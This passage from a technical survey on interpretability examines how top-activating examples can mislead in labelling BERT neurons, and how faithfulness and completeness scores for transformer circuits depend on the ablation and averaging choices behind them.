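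The authors looked for global and dataset-level concepts by counting words, as a rough stand-in for concepts. For each neuron, they sorted a dataset's sentences by activation, divided them into five equal groups, and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from the lowest group to the highest. Unlike a top-ten list, this test uses all the sentences. If the order of the five frequencies were random, a steady rise or fall would happen with probability 2/5! = 2/120, or 1.7 percent, because only two of the 120 possible orders are steady. They tested 915 words and other tokens that occurred at least 100 times in every dataset.

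| Datasets in which the trend is steady | Share of neuron–word pairs |
|---|---|
| A given one | 23–30% |
| A given two | 7–11% |
| A given three | 3–4% |
| All four | 1.9% |

Within any one dataset, steady trends are more than ten times as common as expected by chance, but most don't carry over to the other datasets. This is the study's best evidence for dataset-level concepts.

The 1.9 percent in the last row is far above chance. The chance rate of 1.7 percent applies to a single dataset, and for four independent datasets it is (1/60)⁴, or about 1 in 13 million. The pairs in the last row are also more common than expected from the rates of steady trends in each dataset. About 1.6 percent of pairs had a trend in the same direction in all four datasets, compared with the roughly 0.06 percent expected if trends in different datasets were unrelated. BERT therefore has some global directions,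 though they account for few of the trends in any one dataset.

The words with the most such trends were mainly common ones like "can", "is", "are" and "if", and their trends may reflect grammar more than subject matter. "Can" had a steady trend in all four datasets for 120 neurons. The test also ignores the size of a trend, so a slight but steady rise counts as much as a steep one.

A reader can easily miss a global direction in a list of the ten top-activating sentences. Suppose a neuron's direction combines ten global concepts and each sentence expresses exactly one. The top ten might contain one sentence for each concept, and the reader would see no pattern. Real sentences express several concepts at once, so even a neuron that encodes a single concept may have top examples that share a different, more noticeable one. A reader who relies on top-activating examples can therefore see a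 concept that the neuron does not encode or miss one that it does.

### What top-activating examples leave out

Top-activating examples have another weakness as evidence, which would remain even if every dataset produced the same pattern. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) starts from the premise that a good description should identify both the inputs that activate a neuron strongly and those that don't. Checking a description against top-activating examples tests only the first of these, by measuring recall, the share of strongly activating inputs that fit the description.

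Recall can't penalise a description for being too broad. If all ten top sentences for neuron 221 are questions about songs, then "questions about songs", "questions about music" and "questions" all score 100 percent. Choosing between them requires checking whether the neuron also responds to other questions about songs and about music. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this weakness by randomly doubling the number of inputs that counted as fitting a neuron's correct description. The recall score did not fall for any neuron.

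Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing interpretations on several datasets. This takes little effort and would have immediately shown that the song label did not hold across datasets. Such tests can only rule out a description, however, because one that holds on four datasets might fail on a fifth. The researchers also warn of a practical danger in methods that find a direction for an unwanted bias, such as a gender stereotype, to measure or reduce it. If the direction has been validated on only one dataset, using it in a model that processes whole sentences could have unintended effects elsewhere.

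### How far the result generalises

The study examined one model, and its annotations cover only the final layer. The authors looked only informally at layers 2 and 7, but believe the illusion occurs there too. They also reduced each sentence to a single vector. During its original training, BERT used this vector only to predict whether one passage followed another, so its coordinates may be less meaningful than neurons that help predict words. The authors left for future work the question of whether the illusion is equally common for the activations of individual words or in other models.

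In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) sampled 77 neurons from each of BERT's 12 layers. They constructed an artificial input for each neuron by adjusting a vector step by step to raise the neuron's activation, rather than searching a dataset for top-activating examples. These inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.28, about 3 percent as much, for the best real word in BERT's vocabulary.

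Baeumel and colleagues take this as a sign that real words reveal little about what a neuron encodes. Their conclusion is open to the same objection as deletion tests, because BERT was never trained on such inputs.

The artificial inputs did not resemble any words. In the last layer, their average similarity to the closest word was 0.159, about the same as the similarity between "sofa" and "unit" (0.15) and far below that between "sofa" and "couch" (0.67). The inputs came close to words only when the researchers optimised them for groups of 250 to 450 neurons at once. Individual neurons in BERT therefore don't generally represent words in any layer, although some might still represent broader concepts.

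### Neurons tied to single facts

The most promising exceptions also come from BERT. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons that help the model complete statements such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They worked with a different kind of neuron, one of the 3,072 numbers that each MLP layer computes internally before it writes to the residual stream. They also chose neurons by their effect on the answer instead of by their activation. If $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's normal activation and $P(w)$ is the probability of the correct answer when the activation is set to $w$, the neuron's score is

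$$\bar{w}\int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar{w})\, d\alpha = P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$$

The right-hand side is how much the answer's probability falls when the neuron is set to zero. Dai and colleagues scored neurons on several phrasings of each fact and kept those that scored highly on most phrasings, about four neurons per fact.

Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 percent. The first result is less impressive than it seems, because the neurons had already been selected, using the scores, as ones whose removal lowers that probability.

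A more independent test used text from the web. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on texts that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Ireland and Dublin, but 0.019 on texts that mentioned only the subject and −0.018 on random texts. When Dai and colleagues instead chose neurons by their activation, the averages for the same three kinds of text were 2.47, 2.31 and 2.24. Those neurons were nearly as active on random texts as on texts that mentioned both the subject and the answer, and setting them to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by only 1.5 percent. Selecting neurons by their effect therefore seems to find more specific ones than selecting by activation.

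This doesn't quite rule out the illusion. The average activation on random texts could be near zero even if a few unrelated sentences had very high activations, and those sentences would fill a top-ten list in another dataset. Dai and colleagues published top-activating examples that clearly express the right fact, but they ranked only texts that already mentioned both the subject and the answer.

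Others doubt that "knowledge" is the right label. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to grammar and found a BERT neuron that seemed to encode the plural. Setting it to zero made words such as "these" and "several" less likely, but it did the same to "scattered", which often precedes plural nouns but doesn't require one. They conclude that such neurons capture patterns of word use instead of rules or facts. Setting the neurons for singular and plural to zero changed at most 5.2 percent of the model's choices between right and wrong forms, so the rest of the network usually determined the outcome.

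In GPT-2 small, the neurons that this method finds may not be specific to a fact. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) took the 20 highest-scoring neurons in the last MLP layer for each of 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons were each in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, and setting a prompt's 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. He leaves open whether the same is true of BERT, where Dai and colleagues found that facts about different relations shared almost no neurons.

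The strongest recent evidence that single neurons can have meanings comes from *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026). Yona, Barzilay and colleagues searched the language model Qwen2.5-7B for neurons that respond strongly and consistently to the name of one person or place across different prompts. They found a candidate for each of 200 well-known names. For 131 of these names, reversing the sign of the neuron's activation impaired the model's recall of facts about that person or place without disrupting the model more generally.

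They also replaced the name in a question with "X" and activated the neuron for that name at that position. On questions the model could answer when given the name, a correct answer was among its five most likely next tokens 63 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent when they activated the neuron for a different name. The 63 percent figure is somewhat optimistic because they used the activation strength that worked best for each name. The evidence was weaker in the other six models they tested.

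Even here, the labels may need correcting. The neuron for Barack Obama also responds to most misspellings of his name, and the neuron for Paris responds to the city's name in other languages, so these neurons don't depend on one exact spelling. But the published list gives the same neuron for Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and the same neuron for Troy and Helen of Troy. Some neurons may therefore respond to the last word of a name instead of the person or thing named.

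Neurons that mainly raise the probability of one particular next token might also escape the illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues this because such a neuron's role should not depend much on context. The paper also checks that each set of top-activating examples came from at least two parts of a varied collection of texts. This is a modest safeguard, and the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations only in one kind of text.

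### One neuron, several meanings

Later researchers often explain the BERT result by polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), for instance, attributes the conflicting patterns to "subtle polysemanticity". *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) argues that language models often store more facts than they have neurons, so some neurons must be used for several facts. *NeuronScope* (2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B of a neuron activated by several well-separated groups of text, whose differences would be hidden by a single description of the neuron.

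The usual theory of how this happens is superposition, which Olah and colleagues suggested. In this theory, networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so the directions for different concepts have to overlap. Suppose that in a space of two neurons, songs have the direction (1, 0) and dates have the direction (0.6, 0.8). A sentence that expresses "song" with strength 5 lies at (5, 0), and one that expresses "date" with strength 5 lies at (3, 4), so the first neuron has the value 5 for the song and 3 for the date. Its top-activating examples will be about songs in a dataset full of songs, but they will be sentences with dates in a dataset without any songs, and the neuron will appear to have changed its meaning.

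In this account, unlike the geometric one, the first neuron has a main meaning, and the dates are interference from an overlapping concept. The direction in the earlier example of songs and battles had no meaning of its own.

Shi and colleagues give two reasons for caution about the diagnosis. First, a neuron can respond to several concepts even without superposition. If the directions for two concepts are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), they are orthogonal, but the second neuron has a positive value for both. Second, the illusion can make neurons look more polysemantic than they are. Part of the evidence for superposition is that neurons seem to respond to unrelated things, and some of those observations could come from descriptions that change with the dataset. In that case, the three patterns found for neuron 221 would be clusters of sentences, and counting them as three meanings of the neuron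 would repeat the original mistake.

The choice between these explanations affects what a researcher should do next. If neuron 221 responds to songs, dates and objects taken out of pockets, a longer description would be accurate, and a search for better directions might separate the three. If its top examples are only the sentences at the edge of each dataset, a fifth dataset would probably add another pattern, and no list of patterns would be complete. Top-activating examples can't show which explanation is right, because random directions would look as meaningful as neurons under both. Changing the neuron's activation and measuring how BERT's output changes would give more decisive evidence, but Bolukbasi and colleagues did not do this.

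## How faithfully a circuit reproduces the model

Wang and colleagues set up their three criteria because explanations of model behaviour "can easily be misleading or non-rigorous", and they cite the BERT study as an example. To test the first criterion, faithfulness, they mean-ablate every head outside the circuit and compare the result with the whole model.

### The original score

Let $C(X)$ be the logits that the circuit $C$ produces on a sentence $X$, and let $f(C(X); X)$ be the resulting logit difference. The circuit's performance is the average over IOI sentences:

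$$F(C) = \mathbb{E}_{X}\big[f(C(X); X)\big]$$

$F(M)$ is the same average for the whole model. Wang and colleagues measure faithfulness as $|F(M) - F(C)|$, so a perfect circuit scores 0 and higher scores are worse.

The whole model's logit difference between the right and wrong names averages 3.56. The circuit's average is 0.46 lower, at 3.10, which is 87 percent of the model's. The circuit therefore favours the right name by odds of about 22 to 1, compared with about 35 to 1 for the model.

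A circuit can have a small gap without containing the right heads. Wang and colleagues also scored a "naïve" circuit with only 13 of the 26 heads, leaving out all the Backup and Negative Name Movers, and its gap was 0.1. They call the two results comparable, but by their own definition the naïve circuit is more faithful. Leaving out heads that work against the right answer raises the logit difference, while leaving out heads that support the right answer lowers it, so a circuit that omits both kinds can come close to the full model's logit difference by accident. This is one reason to test completeness and minimality as well as faithfulness.

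### Ratios and divergences

Later papers mostly report a ratio, for which 1 (or 100 percent) is the ideal. Mueller and colleagues use this version in MIB:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, in which every component is ablated. A circuit scores 0 if it does no better than the empty circuit and 1 if it matches the model.

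The subtraction matters because an ablated model may still favor one of the two answers. MIB ablates components by replacing their activations with those from a counterfactual input, which may have the opposite answer. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on the original sentence and −4 on the counterfactual one, so the empty circuit's logit difference is also −4. A circuit with a logit difference of 2 then scores (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75, whereas dividing 2 by 4 would give 0.5. A circuit with a logit difference of −1 still scores 0.375, although it gives the wrong name the higher logit. Percentages from the two formulas are therefore not comparable, and a reader needs to know the baseline to interpret either.

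Both formulas look only at two answers. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens. If the model gives token $t$ the probability $p(t)$ and the circuit gives it $q(t)$, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \ln \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

which is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. Makou and colleagues measure faithfulness this way at the last position in the text.

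Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.5, "John" 0.05 and some third word 0.45, and the circuit gives them 0.25, 0.025 and 0.725. The odds of "Mary" over "John" are 10 to 1 in both cases, so the ratio is a perfect 1. The KL divergence is 0.17, because the circuit is much more likely than the model to output something other than a name. Which measure is better depends on the claim. If the circuit is only supposed to explain the choice between two names, the divergence penalises it for a difference it isn't meant to explain. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, also ran into numerical problems with the KL divergence and scored circuits by differences in probability instead.

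### Scores above 1

A ratio above 1 means that the circuit favours the answer more strongly than the whole model does, which does not make it a better explanation. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, report one of the most extreme cases. They studied sentences that invite a misreading, such as "After the politician signed the bill". If a comma comes next, the bill is what the politician signed, but if "was" comes next, the bill is the subject of a new clause. They built circuits for the small model Pythia-70m out of features. These features are directions found by a second network, which is trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large set.

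The circuit for this kind of sentence had 65 features and a faithfulness of 3.48, meaning that it moved the logit difference about three and a half times as far from the ablated baseline as the whole model did. Hanna and Mueller think the circuit was missing many features that push towards the opposite reading. When they lowered the threshold for including a feature, the score moved slowly and unevenly towards 1, but getting close took many hundreds of features, too many to label by hand. The circuit for another kind of sentence, such as "The guitarist knew the song", had 155 features and scored only 0.20. Hanna and Mueller therefore claim to have described only the most influential features of each mechanism.

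Parts of a model that counteract other parts seem to be common. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, examined how models of three to four billion parameters learn made-up labels from examples in a prompt. They found about two dozen heads, which they call brakes, that lower the score of whichever label appeared last. Removing these heads nearly tripled the model's preference for the right label but left the model biased towards the most recent one. A circuit without the brakes could therefore have a faithfulness score far above 1 while missing the part of the mechanism that corrects this bias.

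Researchers who assemble a circuit head by head may also be tempted to leave out negative parts, because doing so can raise the faithfulness score. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) started from a circuit with a faithfulness of 78 percent and looked for heads missing from it. Adding six of them raised the score to 89 percent, and adding a seventh lowered it to 82 percent. All seven influence the behaviour, so a researcher who left out the seventh to keep the higher score would omit part of what the model does.

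### One score for many circuit sizes

Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers have used "faithfulness" for two goals. One is to find the parts that help the model perform the task, and the other is to find every part that affects the task, whether it helps or hinders. Their benchmark, MIB, has a separate measure for each goal. It scores circuit-finding methods rather than individual circuits, because a method usually ranks all the edges by importance and leaves the cut-off to the researcher.

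For each method, they build circuits with at most 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 percent of the model's edges and plot faithfulness against size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, and 0 is ideal:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

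where $C_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges.

CPR and CMD can rank methods differently, as a simplified example with three circuit sizes shows. Suppose two methods both have a faithfulness of 0 with no edges and 1 with all of them. With half the edges, the first method's circuit scores 1 and the second's scores 1.4. Joining the points with straight lines gives the first method a CPR of 0.75 and the second a CPR of 0.95, so the second is better at finding parts that help. Applying the same rule to the distances from 1 gives CMDs of 0.25 and 0.45, so the second is worse at reproducing the model.

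The choice of measure can change which circuits a method produces. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists later results on the same benchmark, including a leading method with a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 for IOI in the model Gemma-2. These scores can't describe the same curve, because a curve with an average height of 3.20 is on average at least 2.20 away from 1. The same ranking method must have produced a different set of circuits for each measure. A statement that a method "scores well on faithfulness" could therefore refer to either measure.

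CMD clearly separates good methods from useless ones. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the best methods score 0.02 to 0.03 and random rankings score 0.75, which is also the score of circuits that recover nothing with half the edges and everything with all of them. CMD is much less informative about small circuits, which are the ones people can hope to understand, because circuits with up to 1 percent of the edges occupy only 1 percent of the horizontal axis. If a method's circuits recovered nothing with 1 percent of the edges and everything from 2 percent upwards, its CMD would be 0.015, nearly perfect. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) therefore adds summary scores that give small circuits more weight.

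*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) raises a different objection to CMD. If a method correctly gives a counteracting component a large negative score, that component enters the circuit early and lowers its faithfulness, so the method gets a worse CMD for a correct attribution. The objection has some merit for small circuits, which may include a counteracting component before the components it counteracts. But such a circuit does behave differently from the model, which is what CMD is meant to measure.

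### Six choices behind one number

So far the formula has varied and the experiment has stayed the same. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, asked what happens when the experiment varies. They list six choices that a researcher has to make before a faithfulness score exists:

| Choice | Main options | Wang and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
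| How finely to divide the model | Layers, heads and MLP layers, neurons, features | Heads |
| What to ablate | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
| What to insert instead | Zeros, an average, another input's activation, random noise | An average |
| Where in the text | Every token, or with a distinction between token positions | Specific positions |
| Direction | Remove information from a normal run, or restore it to a corrupted one | Remove |
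| Which set of parts to change | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies, and no two had made the same six choices. Some similar options are not equivalent. For example, one can test whether a circuit is enough to produce a behaviour by removing everything outside the circuit from a normal run and checking whether the behaviour survives, or by restoring only the circuit's activations to a corrupted run and checking whether the behaviour returns. The second test is easier to pass because the restored activations can also reach the output along connections outside the circuit.

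Repeating the test of the IOI circuit with edges ablated instead of nodes gave substantially higher scores. Edge ablation is the stricter test because it keeps only the connections among the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues specified, while node ablation keeps all of them. The higher scores are therefore unexpected, and they suggest that the unspecified connections, taken together, push the model's output away from the right answer.

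Resampling instead of averaging lowered the score, and the difference was significant for nodes ($p$ = 0.00001) but not for edges. Ablating at every token position, regardless of where the circuit's heads are supposed to act, also lowered the score. Scores ranged from below 0 to above 100 percent, depending on the combination of these choices.

The published 87 percent comes from one of these combinations, but another fits the claim better. Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular positions. Miller and colleagues argue that the matching test is to ablate edges at specific positions, which gives a median score well over 100 percent. By that test, the circuit leaves out something that lowers the model's performance. Wang and colleagues might have chosen a different set of edges if they had used this test.

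Details that papers seldom discuss also affected the score. It rose steadily with the number of three-name sentences used to compute the averages for mean ablation. The original study used about seven per template. The score was also consistently higher when the right name came second in the sentence than when it came first. Neither difference is evidence about which heads belong in the circuit. Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in two other published circuits, one for completing the documentation of Python functions and one for recalling which sport an athlete plays.

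### What an average can hide

An average over many prompts can be right when the circuit is wrong on each of them. Take two made-up prompts:

| | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit / model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Prompt B | 1 | 4 | 400% |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 | 225% |

Wang and colleagues' method averages over the prompts before comparing, so the gap is 3.5 − 3.5 = 0 and the circuit recovers 100 percent. Yet the circuit is off by 3 logits on each prompt. It also gets the order of confidence wrong, since the model is far more confident on A than on B, while the circuit is slightly more confident on B.

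The order of averaging matters. Averaging the two percentages in the last column gives 225 percent, whereas averaging before computing the percentage gives 100. Miller and colleagues likewise got substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit when they computed a percentage for each sentence before averaging. Hanna and Mueller's 3.48 is also an average of separate ratios, over only 24 sentences of that type, so a few sentences with small denominators could account for part of it.

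Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of the IOI circuit's scores on individual sentences can span up to 50 percentage points, and that a few outliers reach tens of thousands of percent. They conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences, and recommend reporting the worst cases alongside the average.

Wu and colleagues think this worry is mostly misplaced. They define a circuit's unfaithfulness as the distance between its ratio and 1, and find that it tends to be largest on prompts where the model's own response is weakest. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the ratio is 20,000 percent, even though the circuit is off by only about 2 logits. On this view, the extreme scores come from dividing by a number near zero, not from a catastrophic failure of the circuit.

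That account explains the outliers convincingly, but it explains ordinary variation less well, such as when a circuit recovers half of a strong response, as with prompt A. Reporting the gap in logits for each prompt, which involves no division, could separate the outliers from the ordinary variation. In the example, the gap is equally large on both prompts, while the ratios make B look far worse.

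Averaged ratios can also mislead the search for circuits. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of how models check arithmetic, starts with the 100 highest-scoring edges and adds 20 at a time until the average ratio lies between 99 and 101 percent. The search stops there even if the average would keep rising with more edges, and the average may be near 100 percent only because prompts like A and prompts like B happen to cancel at that size. The procedure guarantees a score close to 100 percent for any circuit it returns, so the score is weaker evidence than it seems.

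### When the right circuit depends on the ablation

Miller and colleagues checked whether these disagreements are only a matter of measurement, with a correct circuit that a good enough test would find. They used a model whose workings are fully known because it was built with Tracr, a tool that turns a short program into the weights of a small transformer. The program reads a string of characters and reports, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x.

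The compiled model has two layers with one attention head each, and the program doesn't use the first head or the second MLP layer. The dispute is about a single edge, which runs directly from the input to the second head. The head uses this edge only to get the position of each character, such as first, second or third.

If we ablate the edge by resampling, the inserted activation comes from another string. The third character of that string is also in third position, so the head receives the same positions as before. The output doesn't change, so the edge is left out of the circuit. With the same weights, program and inputs, ablating the edge with zeros removes the positions and makes the model fail, so the edge is included.

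An earlier comparison of three automatic search methods used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, although the methods themselves searched by resampling or an approximation to it. None of them fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues instead used the edges that resampling requires as the correct answer, and had all three methods work with edges. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly, on this program and on one that reverses a string. The methods had appeared to fail because they were tested against a circuit defined by a different kind of ablation.

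They conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task". Under zero ablation, a circuit must include everything needed to produce the output from nothing, including whatever keeps track of position. Under resampling, it needs only what makes the output differ from one input to another. For IOI, they say, a researcher who wants to include the mechanism that decides to output a name should use zero ablation, and one who takes for granted that a name comes next should use mean ablation. Mueller and colleagues similarly argue that if the counterfactual sentence replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name, rather than producing the right name.

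Once someone specifies which information the circuit should account for, the compiled model has a definite right answer and good methods find it, so faithfulness isn't arbitrary. But the case rules out calling a set of edges "the circuit for IOI" without saying what the rest of the model was doing at the time.

### Whether the score picks the better circuit

A score that depends on the method could still be useful for choosing between circuits if it ranked them correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026) by comparing circuits of exactly the same size, so that no circuit could score higher by keeping more of the model.

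They gave each circuit two scores. The first, $F$, is the negative of the average KL divergence between model and circuit on 100 prompts, so higher is better. The second, $Q$, measures behaviour on 100 other prompts. It is the percentage of cases in which the circuit's top answer is the same as the intact model's, mistakes included. (For one task, completing a range of years, $Q$ is the percentage of answers in which the end year comes after the start year.) Of two circuits, the better one, $B$, has the higher $Q$ and the worse one is $W$. The faithfulness score misranks the pair if

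$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{but} \quad F(W) > F(B)$$

For example, suppose circuit $B$ agrees with the model on 97 percent of answers and has a KL divergence of 0.20, while circuit $W$ agrees on 92 percent and has a KL divergence of 0.15. Someone who measures faithfulness by KL divergence will choose $W$ and lose 5 percentage points of agreement.

In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues made the competing circuits by removing components from a known circuit and adding the same number from outside it. The number replaced ranged from one component to 75 percent of the circuit's components. They did this for four published circuits in trained language models, including the one for IOI, and for ten small models from InterpBench, a collection of transformers each trained to implement a specified circuit.

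When $F$ came from resampling, it misranked 4.4 to 7.8 percent of the pairs of altered circuits for the four language-model tasks. A coin toss would misrank half. Other ablations did worse:

| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than (completing a range of years) | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring (completing Python documentation) | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
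| Acronym (predicting the letters of an acronym) | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

For Greater-Than, the score ranked pairs of circuits no better than chance under zero ablation. When it misranked a pair, the circuit it ranked higher was worse by 25.5 points on average, compared with 1.2 points under resampling.

The second experiment used circuits found by four automatic methods. ACDC removes edges one at a time, working back from the output. EAP uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once, EAP-IG refines the estimate by averaging gradients at several points, and Edge-SP learns which edges to keep. Geng and colleagues ran each method 30 times per task and compared the circuits each one produced. On the four language-model tasks, even with resampling, the score misranked 13.2 percent of the pairs from Edge-SP, 15.9 percent from EAP, 20.6 percent from ACDC and 24.4 percent from EAP-IG.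 Overall rates were similar when the KL divergence was replaced with the logit difference or a difference in probabilities. Better search wouldn't solve this problem, because a better circuit was already among the candidates.

### How much the yardstick can bear

The argument depends on $Q$ being a fair measure of which circuit is better, and $Q$ is itself an ablation score. Geng and colleagues have to run a circuit to find its answers, and they always resample everything outside it, so $Q$ measures only which circuit is better under resampling.

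This matters most for the most striking result, the rise in the Greater-Than rate from 4.4 to 53.4 percent. There, the ranking by $Q$ stays fixed while the ablation behind $F$ changes from resampling to zeros. If Miller and colleagues are right that the two ablations set different tasks, a circuit that is good at one may well be poor at the other. The result shows that the two rankings disagree, but it doesn't by itself show that zero ablation is at fault, since a reference ranking based on zero ablation might have made resampling look at fault instead.

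This objection doesn't apply to the results under resampling, because $F$ and $Q$ then use the same ablation, but they still compare different things. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.55 and "John" 0.45. One circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.95 and 0.05. The first has a KL divergence of 0.007 but the wrong top answer, while the second has the right top answer and a divergence of 0.69. Geng and colleagues would rank the second circuit higher and count the faithfulness score's opposite ranking as an error. Yet the first circuit reproduces the model's nearly even split almost exactly, while the second is far more confident than the model. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that small changes near a tie can flip an answer, which is why they also report how serious each misranking is.

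Under resampling, most misrankings involve only a small loss in $Q$. Each of the 100 test prompts had three resampled inputs, so on a task with one answer per prompt, $Q$ rests on 300 answers and one answer changes it by a third of a point. Among the altered language-model circuits, the median loss was 1 point, or three answers in 300. A different set of 100 prompts could reverse many gaps of that size. Only 333 of the 2,879 misrankings had a loss of 5 points or more. For the circuits found by automatic search, the average loss was between 0.9 and 2 points, depending on the method. The misranking rates of 13.2 to 24.4 percent therefore suggest that faithfulness can't reliably separate good circuits from slightly better ones.

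The InterpBench models allow a check that doesn't rely on $Q$ alone, because their designers specified the right circuit in advance. Under resampling, the score misranked at most 9.3 percent of the comparisons between the specified circuit and an altered one, and the circuits it wrongly favoured were worse by no more than 0.34 points on average in any task. Under zero ablation, the error rate reached 77 percent in one task. It was 72 percent in another, where the wrongly favoured circuits were worse by 61 points on average. This is good evidence against using zero ablation to choose circuits in these models, and fairly reassuring evidence about resampling. It is less clear how far these results apply to ordinary language models, which weren't trained to contain a specified circuit. The published Docstring circuit, for instance, gave the model's answer only 34 percent of the time in this test.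 Its discoverers had used the more lenient method of restoring the circuit's activations to a corrupted run.

### Restoring the missing signals

Geng and colleagues also propose a cause, which they call context distortion. Ablating the rest of the model changes the inputs to the circuit's own components, so those components compute something they would not have computed in the intact model. A circuit that is robust to the replacement signals may therefore score higher than a better circuit that isn't. Resampling doesn't reliably prevent this, because an activation that was natural in a sentence about Alice and Bob may be disruptive in one about Mary and John.

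To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and, without changing either circuit, restored the signals that some of the excluded connections carry in the intact model on the same prompt. In 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 that had used resampling, restoring some set of connections reversed the ranking, so that the better circuit had the higher faithfulness score. In 60 cases, it was enough to restore about 5 percent of the groups of connections, typically the excluded inputs of a single component.

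The result doesn't show that 96 percent of all misrankings have this cause, because the cases were not a random sample. Geng and colleagues chose pairs with a loss of at least half a point and a misranking that persisted on a second set of prompts, which sensibly kept out accidental near-ties. The search also had up to 50 attempts per case, ten at each of five levels of restoration. At the highest level, which restored 80 percent of the groups, at least one of the ten attempts succeeded in 92 cases. If the attempts were independent, a 22 percent chance of success on each would be enough to produce that result.

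Each successful restoration also had to work on new prompts, which rules out a lucky fit to the first set. But rankings may simply be easy to overturn. The most informative comparison would be to run the same search on pairs that the score had ranked correctly, which the 100 cases don't include. If restoring a few signals reversed those rankings just as often, the experiment would show that faithfulness scores are fragile and that the intact model's signals don't tend to favour the better circuit.

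The experiment shows that changing only the surroundings of two circuits can change which one looks more faithful, but it doesn't supply a better score. Geng and colleagues caution that the restored signals may carry information the circuit could not have computed itself, so a circuit that does well with them may be getting part of the answer from outside. The paper leaves open how to isolate a circuit without either distorting its computation by removing the signals or helping it by keeping them.

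## Completeness: whether the circuit leaves anything out

A circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour perfectly and still omit half of the parts the model uses. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that contains two identical sub-circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, which have no heads in common. The model runs both and joins their results with an OR, so it succeeds if either does. A researcher who finds only $C_1$ and ablates everything else will see no loss in performance, because $C_1$ can do the task alone. $C_1$ therefore gets a perfect faithfulness score, even though the full model also uses $C_2$.

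Training is unlikely to produce exact duplicates of a head, but two heads that behave differently across ordinary text may do the same thing on the one narrow task that a circuit study covers.

### Removing the same parts from circuit and model

Wang and colleagues' test for missing parts is to remove the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then compare what remains. For a set $K$ of heads in the circuit, the incompleteness score is

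$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

where $F$ is the average logit difference, $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without $K$, and $M \setminus K$ is the whole model without $K$. A circuit is complete if this score is small for every possible $K$. When $K$ is empty, the score is the faithfulness gap, so completeness includes faithfulness as a special case.

In the OR example, let performance be 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails:

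| Proposed circuit | Removed ($K$) | Circuit without $K$ | Model without $K$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C_1$ | nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $C_1$ | $C_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $C_1$ and $C_2$ | nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $C_1$ and $C_2$ | $C_1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $C_1$ and $C_2$ | $C_2$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $C_1$ and $C_2$ | both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows that the proposed circuit omits $C_2$. Removing $C_1$ leaves nothing of the proposed circuit, but the model still works using $C_2$. The larger circuit behaves exactly like the model under every removal.

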